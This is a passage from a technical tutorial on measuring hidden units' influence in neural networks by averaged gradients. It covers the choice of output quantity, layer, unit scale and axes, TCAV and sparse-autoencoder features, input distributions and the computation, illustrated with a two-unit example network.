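On a single input the factor is the same for every unit, so all three quantities rank the units the same way. When averaged over many inputs, they can give different rankings, because the factor weights each input. Suppose a unit has the same bracket on 100 cat images, and the network classifies 99 of them with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.5. If the quantity is the probability, the image at 0.5 supplies about a fifth of the total. This weighting suits someone who wants to know what would change the network's probabilities, since they barely move on the other 99 images, but not someone who wants to know how the network recognises a typical cat, because each of the clearest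 examples gets very little weight.

The two-unit network shows how far this can go. Let 3z₁ − z₁z₂ be the "cat" logit, and let "dog", the only other class, have a logit of 0. The derivatives with respect to z₁ are:

| Input | "Cat" logit | p | Derivative of logit | Derivative of p | Derivative of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.953 | 3 | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| B | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
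| C | −2 | 0.119 | −1 | −0.105 | −0.881 |
| Average | | | 1 | 0.076 | −0.157 |

z₁ has a positive influence on the probability and a negative influence on the log-probability, although the two derivatives have the same sign on every input. The log-probability gives most weight to input C, where the network assigns "cat" a low probability and increasing z₁ lowers that probability.

Something similar happens in a real model. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used integrated gradients to score the prompt tokens for 120 questions, taking the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token in turn as the output. The rankings from log-probability and probability had a rank correlation of 0.47, lower than either had with the logit (0.57 and 0.62). At any one point, the gradients of a probability and its logarithm are proportional, so apart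 from rounding error, this disagreement must come from averaging along the path from the baseline.

For an input whose correct class is i, the loss equals −log pᵢ, so a unit's influence on the loss is its influence on log pᵢ with the sign reversed. Inputs that the network gets badly wrong dominate the average, so the loss is useful mainly for studying errors.

Log-odds avoid the weighting. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a work on tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, shows that the loss gradient at the logits must vanish as confidence approaches 1, while the log-odds gradient there does not. It therefore considers replacing the loss with log-odds. Computing log-odds from the logits, as aᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials, is safer than computing them from the probability, which a computer may round to exactly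 1 when it is near 1.

### Why a single logit is ambiguous

Many researchers avoid the softmax factor by differentiating the logit itself, but the probabilities don't determine the logits uniquely. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by eᵗ, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount t can be any function of the input, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that such a function can change the gradient of each logit arbitrarily while leaving the loss and its gradient unchanged.

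Suppose we add 2z₂ to both logits in the two-unit network. The logits for "cat" and "dog" go from 1 and 0 to 5 and 4 on input B, and from −2 and 0 to 6 and 8 on input C. The probability of "cat" is still 0.731 on B and 0.119 on C. But the influence of z₂ on the "cat" logit changes sign, from −4/3 to 2/3, and z₁, whose influence is still 1, now ranks first. The difference between the two logits is still 3z₁ − z₁z₂, so its derivatives do not change.

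Training does not remove the ambiguity, since the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap by weighting the maps of a convolutional layer by their average derivatives. In their examples, the heatmaps based on logits shifted to the top-left corner of the image, whatever the class, while those based on probabilities stayed on the object. They think a similar shift could arise by accident, but they give no case of one in an unmodified network.

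Logit gradients in ordinary networks usually pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also reflects how typical the image is of its class. In their experiments, strengthening this property through training made the gradients better at identifying unimportant pixels, and weakening it made them worse. So the derivative of a cat logit may well reflect what images of cats look like rather than what separates cats from other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

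Large common offsets occur in practice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, and that a method that divides up the logit's value produced an inverted map of important tokens when it started from this raw logit. An average derivative avoids this failure because the derivative of a constant offset is zero. Only the part of an offset that varies with the hidden units can affect it. The paper subtracts the mean of all the logits, which cancels both the constant and the varying parts of the offset.

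Subtracting the mean still doesn't make a logit a good comparison between classes, because with hundreds of classes the average of the other logits depends little on the one or two serious rivals. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) changed images in small steps along different gradients, using nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Following the gradient of the logit, or of the logit minus the average of the others, raised the logit. Following the gradient of the logit minus that of its strongest rival, or of the probability-weighted contrast in the bracket above, raised the probability and the accuracy. These results show that the choice of quantity matters in ordinary networks as well as doctored ones. They aren't evidence that one quantity is better, since following a quantity's gradient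 naturally raises that quantity.

In the same reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also ran a test at a hidden layer, using bird photographs for which the network had at least two plausible species. On average, the second most likely species held 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring that species. Its share rose to 0.461 when the regions were chosen using the logit, and to 0.759 when they were chosen using the probability.

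Other comparisons disagree on whether logits or probabilities work better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of integrated gradients and found logits worse than probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. An earlier benchmark, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), found that methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. All these tests concern regions or pixels of single images and do not involve weighting inputs across a population, so they are weak evidence about averaged scores for hidden units.

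*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that logits remain the more common choice. The usual reason is that the gradient vanishes on confident predictions, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives this reason for attributing logits in language models. It also notes that stopping at the logits misses components that suppress an answer. For example, a unit that acts only on the "dog" logit has zero influence on the "cat" logit, even if it is the main reason that the network rejects "cat".

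### Comparing two classes

A comparative quantity, the score for one class minus the score for another, specifies which alternative the class is compared with. Leino and colleagues illustrated this with VGG16, an image classifier that has separate classes for "sports car" and "convertible". They measured influence at conv4_1, a convolutional layer in the middle of the network, to find the feature map (the units that apply one detector across the image) with the most influence on the difference between the two class scores. To see what the most influential units responded to, they used each unit as the quantity of interest and measured the influence of the pixels on it.

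For most of the cars shown, the top feature map highlighted the roof, as one would hope, since a convertible's roof folds away. When Leino and colleagues used the "sports car" output alone on one of the images, the top two units highlighted a wheel and the side of the car, which sports cars and convertibles have in common. These results come from a few selected images. The researchers do not count how often the roof ranks first across the class, or remove the feature map to see whether the network then confuses the two kinds of car.

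Their comparative quantity is a difference of probabilities, not logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it, but its gradient still contains the softmax factor. If the two classes share nearly all the probability, the difference is about 2p − 1, whose derivative is twice that of p, so images the network classifies confidently again count for little. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, instead subtract logits. To study grammatical agreement in a language model, for example, they subtract the logit of "are" from that of "is". A logit difference equals log(pᵢ/pₖ), so it is also unaffected by a shift common to all logits, and it gives confidently classified images full weight.

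This full weight can be a drawback when neither class is plausible. On a photograph of a boat, "cat" and "dog" may each have a probability of one in a million, yet the derivative of their logit difference counts as much as on a photograph of a cat. Restricting the distribution of interest to inputs on which at least one of the two classes is plausible solves this problem. A difference of probabilities automatically gives the other inputs little weight. It also lies between −1 and 1, which is one reason that *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference when comparing prompts.

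Sometimes several outputs count as the same answer. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and a sentence about a war that began in 1732 can end with any later year. *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable years and subtracts those of the other years. The same could be done for breeds. This is better than picking one breed to represent all dogs, because a unit that only shifts probability from one breed to another is then assigned no influence.

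### A rule for choosing

The output quantity should measure the smallest change in the output that would count as a change in the behaviour. For a choice between two classes, this is the difference between their logits, averaged over inputs where both classes are plausible. For one class against all others, it is the log-odds of that class. The probability is the right quantity when its value matters, for example when a lender refuses any applicant whose probability of default exceeds a threshold. The loss is right for explaining errors on labelled data, and a hidden unit's activation is right for finding what influences that unit. A single raw logit is hard to justify unless a later step uses the logit itself.

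Some quantities are unsuitable because their derivatives are zero for reasons unrelated to the units. The predicted label and the accuracy stay constant under small changes, except at a boundary between classes. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Jacobian Scopes* that the KL divergence between the network's current output distribution and the distribution after a small change has the same problem. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero at every input. To study the whole distribution with a first derivative, they find the direction in the model's final hidden state to which the distribution is most sensitive, and differentiate the state's component in that direction.

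Other poor choices produce plausible numbers, so they need a check. If subtracting the mean logit changes the ranking of the units, the original ranking depended partly on a shift common to all the logits, which cannot affect any prediction. If a handful of inputs account for most of the average, as happens with probabilities when the network is nearly always certain, the score reflects those inputs rather than the population. If a unit's influence changes sign between probability and log-odds, its effect differs between inputs the network is confident about and inputs it is uncertain about. It is better to report these two groups separately than to choose the quantity that gives the expected sign.

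## Choosing the layer and the unit

After fixing the quantity of interest, the analyst has to choose a layer and the units to score in it. The analyst can differentiate with respect to any number the network computes, or any combination of them, so a unit can be a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction that matches no single neuron. These choices can change the influence ranking even when the network computes the same function.

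### What can serve as a unit

A neuron is the simplest unit because it has one value per input, but its values before and after the nonlinear function are different units. Suppose z₂ in the two-unit network is the output of a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and the ReLU receives a negative number on input A. On A, the derivative with respect to z₂ is −1, but the derivative with respect to the value before the ReLU is 0, because a small change in that value does not change z₂. Using the value before the ReLU therefore changes the average from −4/3 to −1. If the ReLU for z₁ receives positive numbers on all three inputs, z₁ still scores 1 and the two units tie in absolute value.

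A convolutional feature map has one value for each position in the image. Each map at VGG16's conv4_1 layer has 28 × 28 = 784 values, so the analyst needs a rule for turning 784 derivatives into one score. Their sum is the rate at which the output changes when every value in the map rises equally. Summing also makes scores easier to compare across images, because an object can move without changing which map responds to it. The mean gives the same ranking within a layer, but not between layers whose maps differ in size. With either the sum or the mean, positive derivatives at some positions can cancel negative ones at others. Taking the largest absolute derivative avoids this and favours maps that strongly affect the output at one position, but it discards the sign.

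An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, adds a vector o to the residual stream at each position. One way to reduce this to a single number is to multiply the head's output by 1 + ε and differentiate with respect to ε at zero. The result is the dot product of the gradient with o, summed over positions. This score includes the head's output as a factor, so it isn't comparable with a neuron's plain derivative.

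In a transformer, the residual stream also carries much of the information past any particular neuron or head, so the lower part of the slice must output that information along with the unit's activation. By slice invariance, the unit's score does not depend on how the lower part does this.

### What changes with depth

Each logit in a classifier is usually a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. A unit's influence on a logit is then its weight for every input, so the average gradient is exact but only repeats the weight. In earlier layers, there is more nonlinear computation between the units and the logits, so the gradients vary more between inputs and their average describes each one less well.

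Leino and colleagues found that one class-wide ranking of hidden units works nearly as well as a separate ranking for each image, but they found this in a late layer. They used images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and set units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, which follows all the convolutional layers, to zero in order of influence. They compared the results with integrated gradients on pixels, so the experiment contrasts one late layer with the input and does not show how generalisation changes in between.

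Derivatives also tend to predict the effects of real changes better in late layers. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2's activations in random directions and compared the actual change in loss with the gradient's prediction. The two correlated most strongly for later layers and small perturbations.

A late layer can lose detail. A unit that responds to sports cars as a whole will have a large influence on the "sports car" score, but we learn little from this about which parts of the car the network uses. Leino and colleagues used an earlier layer, conv4_1, to find a wheel and a roof. Fully connected layers also lack a separate unit for each position.

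Simple information can persist in later layers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations at each layer. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose in the later layers. A classifier may be able to read a colour from a late layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, so the derivative is needed as well. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, stripes affected the "zebra" score in earlier layers, whereas the effect of a person's race on the "ping-pong ball" score grew stronger towards the output.

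A reasonable default is the latest layer whose units still separate the parts or concepts in question. Scores from different layers need some correction for scale before they are ranked together, and the scale of the units is a problem even within a layer.

### The scale of a unit

Let a ReLU unit have incoming weights w and bias b, and let y be the values in the layer below. Because a ReLU only cuts off negative values, multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10:

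ReLU(10w·y + 10b) = 10 × ReLU(w·y + b)

If we also divide the unit's outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network gives the same output on every input. But the unit's value is now 10 times as large, and a change of 0.01 in it has a tenth of its former effect. The output's derivative with respect to the unit, and therefore the unit's influence, falls to a tenth.

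In the two-unit network, the new unit is 10z₂, and the upper part divides it by 10 before using it. The influence of the second unit goes from −1.33 to −0.133, while that of z₁ stays at 1. The first unit now ranks highest, although the network's behaviour has not changed. The training loss does not determine which version is right, since it depends only on the outputs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the scale at which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall, but that scale has no evident connection with how much the unit matters.

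Slice invariance allows a hidden unit's score to change when the unit is rescaled, because the unit's values differ between the two versions, and linear agreement requires the score to change. Converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius also changes its score, but a person chose that scale and knows what one degree means, whereas nobody knows what an increase of 1 in a hidden unit means.

This objection appeared soon after the measure did. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, attribute it to *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which proposed conductance instead. They proved that conductance multiplies the unit's derivative by the unit's change at each step along a path from a baseline to the actual input, then sums the products. If a unit's values are 10 times as large, its changes are too, which cancels the smaller derivative.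 However, conductance needs a baseline and scores one input at a time.

Two simpler remedies work directly on a population of inputs. One multiplies the influence by the unit's standard deviation over the inputs, and the other multiplies each derivative by the activation before averaging. The table shows the results of both for the two-unit network. The last column shows the results after subtracting 2 from z₂ and adding it back in the upper part, which also leaves the function unchanged.

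| Score | z₁ | z₂ | z₂ multiplied by 10 | z₂ minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 1 | −1.33 | −0.133 | −1.33 |
| Influence × standard deviation | 0.47 | −2.18 | −2.18 | −2.18 |
| Average of derivative × activation | 0.67 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −0.67 |

Both remedies are unaffected by the rescaling, but neither satisfies linear agreement. The activation is measured from zero and the standard deviation from the mean, so shifting a unit changes only the activation-based score. For example, subtracting 2 from z₂ reduces its score from five times the size of z₁'s to the same size. This dependence on zero is harmless if zero has a meaning, as it does for a ReLU neuron, where it means the neuron is off. An entry of the residual stream has no such natural zero, so the standard deviation is safer there.

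The standard deviation has its own problems. It is zero when the distribution of interest is a single input, so the analyst has to compute it over a wider population. It can also be dominated by outliers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lay along one direction in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Multiplying by the standard deviation would rank those coordinates higher for almost any quantity of interest. Leaving out the first token position cuts that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the analyst has to check each model.

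### Dependence on the chosen axes

A unit's derivative measures what happens when the hidden state moves along that unit's axis. The state can just as well move along any other direction v of length 1. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes, called the directional derivative, is

d/dε g(z + εv) at ε = 0 = ∇g(z) · v

where ∇g(z) is the gradient and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a fixed v, averaging over inputs gives the dot product of v with the average gradient. So after computing the average gradient once, one can find the influence of every direction in the layer without running the network again.

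The average gradient in the two-unit network is (1, −4/3), which has length 5/3. Suppose we rotate the axes and describe the hidden state by two new coordinates:

u₁ = (3z₁ − 4z₂)/5 and u₂ = (4z₁ + 3z₂)/5

The first axis points along (3/5, −4/5), the direction of the average gradient, and has influence 3/5 + 16/15 = 5/3. The second has influence 4/5 − 4/5 = 0. All the measured influence now falls on one unit, whereas z₁ and z₂ had scores of similar size. Such a rotation exists for any layer whose average gradient isn't zero, so a finding that only a few units are influential always depends on the axes. The second unit, u₂, still affects the output, but its derivatives on inputs A, B and C are 1.8, 0.2 and −2, which average to zero.

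The architecture gives some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units, but little reason to treat individual entries of the residual stream that way. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer of neurons before the ReLU generally gives a different network. The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, which could be adjusted to cancel out a rotation, apart from some details of how the model normalises the stream. In trained models, though, the stream's axes are not entirely interchangeable, since massive activations occur in particular coordinates.

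One response is to derive the axes from the network's own derivatives. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses directions that promote particular words. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) take the same averaged Jacobian and compute its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where amplification falls off quickly across the 2,304 directions, they kept the top 1,536 and discarded the rest of each activation. This made concepts easier to detect from a few coordinates on SAEBench, one of their two benchmarks. They warn that the discarded directions may still matter in particular contexts, as u₂ does in the small example.

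### Directions for human concepts

TCAV takes its directions from examples of a concept. To test whether stripes matter to the "zebra" score, an analyst collects images of striped things and random images, and records the activations both sets produce at some layer. If the layer is convolutional, the values at all positions go into one long vector. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images on which ∇g · v is positive, where g is the zebra logit.

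Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keeps a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one GoogLeNet layer, this test removed a spurious high score for "dotted" on zebras.

The paper also tested TCAV where the answer was approximately known. The networks were trained on pictures with printed captions, some of them wrong. Their accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much they relied on the image, and TCAV scores closely tracked that accuracy. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

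A version of TCAV that keeps the size of the derivatives is an influence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines it as the average directional derivative over the images that the network assigns to a class. It can differ sharply from the fraction of derivatives that are positive. For u₂, that fraction is 2/3 while the influence is 0.

TCAV also has the scale problem, even though it uses only signs. Suppose that the concept's boundary in the two-unit network is z₁ + z₂ = c, so v points along (1, 1). The directional derivatives on A, B and C are proportional to 2, 0 and −3, which gives a score of 1/3. If we multiply z₂ by 10, the perpendicular to the same boundary points along (1, 0.1), and the derivatives with respect to the second unit are also a tenth as large, so that unit's contribution shrinks by a factor of 100. The directional derivatives become proportional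 to 2.99, 0.99 and −1.02, and the score doubles to 2/3.

Using the average activation on concept images minus the average on random images as the vector avoids this problem. The rescaled unit's component of that vector grows by a factor of 10, which exactly offsets the smaller derivative, so the signs stay the same. This vector also comes closer to describing how the hidden state moves when the concept is present, whereas the perpendicular to a boundary describes how to detect the concept, which can be a different direction.

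### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone naming concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's hidden state z from a few items in a large dictionary:

z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each dₖ is a fixed vector called the decoder direction, and each aₖ measures how strongly feature k is present. Of the many thousands of aₖ, only a few dozen might be nonzero at a given token. Raising aₖ slightly moves the hidden state along dₖ, so the derivative with respect to feature k is ∇g · dₖ, another directional derivative. The scale problem recurs here, because doubling dₖ and halving aₖ would double this derivative without changing the reconstruction. Many autoencoders fix the scale by giving every decoder direction length 1, though features still differ in their typical activation size.

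People often choose features whose activations correlate well with a behaviour, then intervene on them to change it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple case where this fails. Two coordinates always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect, so the output's derivative with respect to it is correctly zero.

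Guo and colleagues compared derivatives with linear probes, which predict the output from a feature's activation, on four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder. When they added a small multiple of a decoder direction to the hidden state, the average derivative matched the actual effect almost exactly, while the probe's coefficient was typically more than 100 times too large. To estimate the effect of removing a feature, they multiplied the derivative by the activation. This predicted the sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, against 17% to 35% for the probes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probes, because they read only the last token and so predicted no effect for features active elsewhere, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

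They also prove that no statistic computed only from natural activations and outputs can determine these derivatives in general. If the hidden state never varies along some direction in the data, the output could have any slope in that direction without changing any observation. Backpropagation can compute the slope because it uses the network itself.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested how much the gradient adds to the activation when ranking features. They scored features in Gemma 2 9B Instruct by derivative times activation, averaged over tokens, and used reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. Setting the 10 top features at layer 9 to zero reduced exact matches from 100% to 51%. When they ranked by activation alone, accuracy fell only to 92%. Zeroing the top half of the active features gave these results at three depths:

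| Layer | Ranked by derivative × activation | Ranked by activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31% | 53% |
| 20 | 9% | 74% |
| 31 | 7% | 70% |

The gradient was more useful in the later layers. Depth may not be the only reason, because each layer has its own autoencoder. At layer 9, the two rankings shared just 18% of their top halves.

Gradients can also shape the dictionary itself. An ordinary autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations that vary most, and may leave out a small one with a large effect on the output. Olmo and colleagues first checked that real differences between activations matter more than arbitrary directions. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss had larger derivatives along the difference between two actual hidden states than along random directions. They then trained autoencoders that choose the active features at each token by

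aₖ × (1 + β|∇L · dₖ|)

where L is the language model's loss and β sets the weight of the gradient. Adding one of the resulting directions to the hidden state raised the probability of the words most associated with it by over five times as much, on average, as with a standard autoencoder of the same type. These results come from GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards.

A ranking of features is unreliable if the dictionary changes between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The massive activations caused this, because several partly aligned features can jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and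 each run finds a different combination. Removing one of these features upsets the balance among the rest. Although this ranking used ablation, a feature that exists in only one training run is a doubtful unit under any score. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker, about 90% of the top features recurred. Removing that direction before training raised the share that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Leaving features aligned with it out of the ranking worked as well and required no retraining.

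Even a feature that recurs in every run may act differently in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring this by intervening on the same feature in several contexts and comparing how the logits change. If the changes differ widely, the feature's average derivative combines several effects, and computing a separate average for each context will be more informative than a single score.

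## Choosing the inputs and estimating the average

The remaining choice is the distribution of interest. It can be a single image, a class, a whole dataset, slightly altered copies of one image, or the line from a baseline to an image. For a class or a dataset, the analyst usually has only a sample of the inputs, so the score is an estimate with sampling error.

### Five distributions for one network

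In the two-unit network, suppose again that the "cat" logit is 3z₁ − z₁z₂ and the "dog" logit is 0. The network then labels inputs A and B "cat" and input C "dog". The table gives each unit's influence under five distributions. For simplicity, the cloud and the line are drawn through the hidden values.

| Distribution of interest | What the average describes | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input C alone | Sensitivity at one input | −1 | −2 |
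| Gaussian cloud around C | Sensitivity near that input | −1 | −2 |
| Straight line from (0, 0) to C | Sensitivity between a baseline and that input | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | Sensitivity across the "cat" class | 2 | −1 |
| A, B and C | Sensitivity across the dataset | 1 | −4/3 |

The points on the line are (2t, 4t), with t rising from 0 to 1. Along the line, the derivative with respect to z₁ is 3 − 4t, which falls from 3 to −1 and averages 1. The line therefore gives z₁ a positive score, although the derivative at C is negative. The cloud gives the same scores as C alone because the derivatives of this g are linear in z₁ and z₂, so symmetric noise cancels. In a real network, the cloud's scores can differ greatly from those at C alone.

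### Noise around one input

Averaging over a cloud is a remedy for gradients that change erratically from one point to the next. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a very short distance in a random direction, so that the first and last versions looked identical to a person and the network classified every version correctly. The derivatives with respect to one pixel still fluctuated strongly along the way. They proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the image. For a hidden unit, the corresponding score is

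(1/n) × the sum over k = 1, …, n of ∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel.

For example, a ReLU that receives −0.1 has a slope of 0, so its plain gradient is 0 even though the ReLU is close to switching on. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the input makes it positive about 31% of the time. The slope is 1 in those cases, so the smoothed gradient, which is the average slope, is about 0.31.

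Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on the image classifier Inception, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map is. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. But they also say a noisy map could accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that reliance.

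The noisy copies can also be impossible images. If a pixel is black, half of the noise values make it darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains after smoothing to such out-of-range samples, and puts their share as high as 12.6%. A Gaussian distribution around the input is compatible with the axioms of Leino and colleagues, but it loses much of the protection against unrealistic inputs that distributional marginality offers.

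The analyst could add the noise to the hidden values instead of the image. This takes less computation because the lower part of the network runs only once, but it can produce combinations of hidden values that no input would produce, such as one with a negative ReLU output. Adding noise to the image avoids this problem because the lower part of the network then computes the hidden values from the noisy image.

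*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) develops a theory of why adding noise reduces noise. It groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights. NoiseGrad averages over different networks rather than different inputs, so its result isn't an influence in the sense used here.

Smoothing is mainly useful for single inputs, because an average over many real images already evens out local fluctuations without added noise. If an analyst adds noise anyway, it is better to use more images than more noisy copies of each. Suppose the derivatives have a standard deviation of 2 between images and another 2 between noisy copies of one image, and the analyst can compute 5,000 gradients. The standard error of the class average is 0.20 with 50 copies of each of 100 images, and 0.04 with one copy of each of 5,000 images.

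### The line from a baseline

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Before the multiplication, the average is the influence for a uniform distribution of inputs on that line. It measures the output's average sensitivity as the input changes from the baseline to its actual value.

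The result depends on the baseline. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a baseline as expressing the absence of a feature, and lists a black image, a white image and the average of the two as common choices. For the language model BERT, Lu and colleagues used the embedding of the token that marks a hidden word, because they argued that it carries no information. Most points on either kind of line are unnatural inputs, such as a photograph at 10% of its brightness, a drawback the line shares with the cloud.

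For a hidden unit, the analyst also has to choose whether the path is a straight line in the input or in the hidden layer. A straight line between two images usually becomes a curve in the hidden layer, because the lower part of the network is nonlinear. Suppose that, as the input moves from the baseline to C, the hidden values are (2t, 4t²) instead of (2t, 4t). The endpoints are the same, but the derivative for z₁ is now 3 − 4t², which averages 5/3 instead of 1. A straight line in the input is easier to defend, because the network can reach every hidden state on the resulting curve.

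### Classes and mixtures of groups

"All cat images" can mean the images that people have labelled "cat" or those that the network labels "cat". The first group includes cats that the network misclassifies and excludes foxes that it classifies as cats. Averaging over the first group is better for studying how the network processes cats, including those it misclassifies, while the second group is better for studying what leads the network to output "cat".

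By distribution linearity, each group in a dataset counts in proportion to its share of the inputs. Suppose 90% of loan applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed, and two hidden units have these influences on the model's score:

| Unit | Employees | Self-employed | All applicants (90/10) | Equal weights (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Unit a ranks first in the overall average, although it has no effect on the self-employed and unit b has a very large one. An analyst who looked only at the top unit would miss what drives the model's decisions for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of the applicants. No signs cancel here, so the ranking is due entirely to weighting. With these proportions, a unit that affects only the minority must have nine times the effect of a unit that affects only the majority to get the same score.

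The 90/10 weights are right for predicting how the model's average score responds when a unit changes slightly for every applicant, but wrong for checking whether the model treats any group unusually. Such weights can also be an accident of how someone collected the data. For example, a photo archive may contain a larger share of daytime pictures than the camera will take in use.

It is therefore best to compute the average for each group first. The average for any mixture of groups can then be calculated from these without running the network again. This only helps with groups the analyst has thought to separate. To find others, it is useful to check whether the inputs with the largest derivatives for a unit have something in common.

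### Computing the average

The computation itself is short:

1. Draw n inputs from the distribution of interest.
2. Run each one forward through the network, keeping the hidden values at the slice.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, which must be a single number per input.
4. Run one backward pass from that number to the slice and stop there.
5. Store the resulting gradient, which has one entry per unit.
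6. Average the n gradients for each unit.

Several inputs can share a backward pass. If we sum the quantity being differentiated over a batch of 32 images, the derivative of the sum with respect to one image's hidden values is that image's own derivative, because the other images' quantities do not depend on those values. This requires the network to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalisation makes the images in a batch affect one another, and dropout switches units off at random. Taking the batch mean divides every derivative by the batch size, so images in a smaller final batch get too much weight.

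Storing each gradient separately makes it possible to regroup the inputs later. For the 4,096 units of VGG16's first fully connected layer, a thousand gradients take up about 16 megabytes. A convolutional layer can have hundreds of thousands of values per image, so it may be necessary to keep only running totals of the derivatives and their squares for each group. These totals are enough to compute the mean and its standard error.

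For one quantity, each input needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass, however many units the layer has. Ablating the units one at a time would take a separate run of the upper part for each unit. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.6 seconds on a single GPU for one image on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. That is about 14 milliseconds per gradient, so the gradients for a thousand images would take about 14 seconds on the same hardware, which is now old.

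A full Jacobian takes much more computation than the gradient of a single output, because backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each output coordinate. For the 1,000 class logits of an ImageNet classifier, that means 1,000 backward passes per image. Relating a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to its final layer takes 2,304 passes per prompt for a single final token position, since the residual stream has 2,304 entries. Running several passes in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Forward-mode differentiation takes one pass per hidden unit, with each pass covering all the outputs, so it needs fewer passes only if the layer has fewer units than there are outputs.

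The full matrix is often unnecessary. For example, one backward pass from the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits is enough to measure influence on that difference. An averaged Jacobian is useful when the analyst wants many quantities, because the influence on any fixed weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of the matrix's rows. If the matrix holds logit derivatives, this does not work for probabilities, because the softmax factor differs between inputs and the analyst has to apply it before averaging.

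### The sampling error

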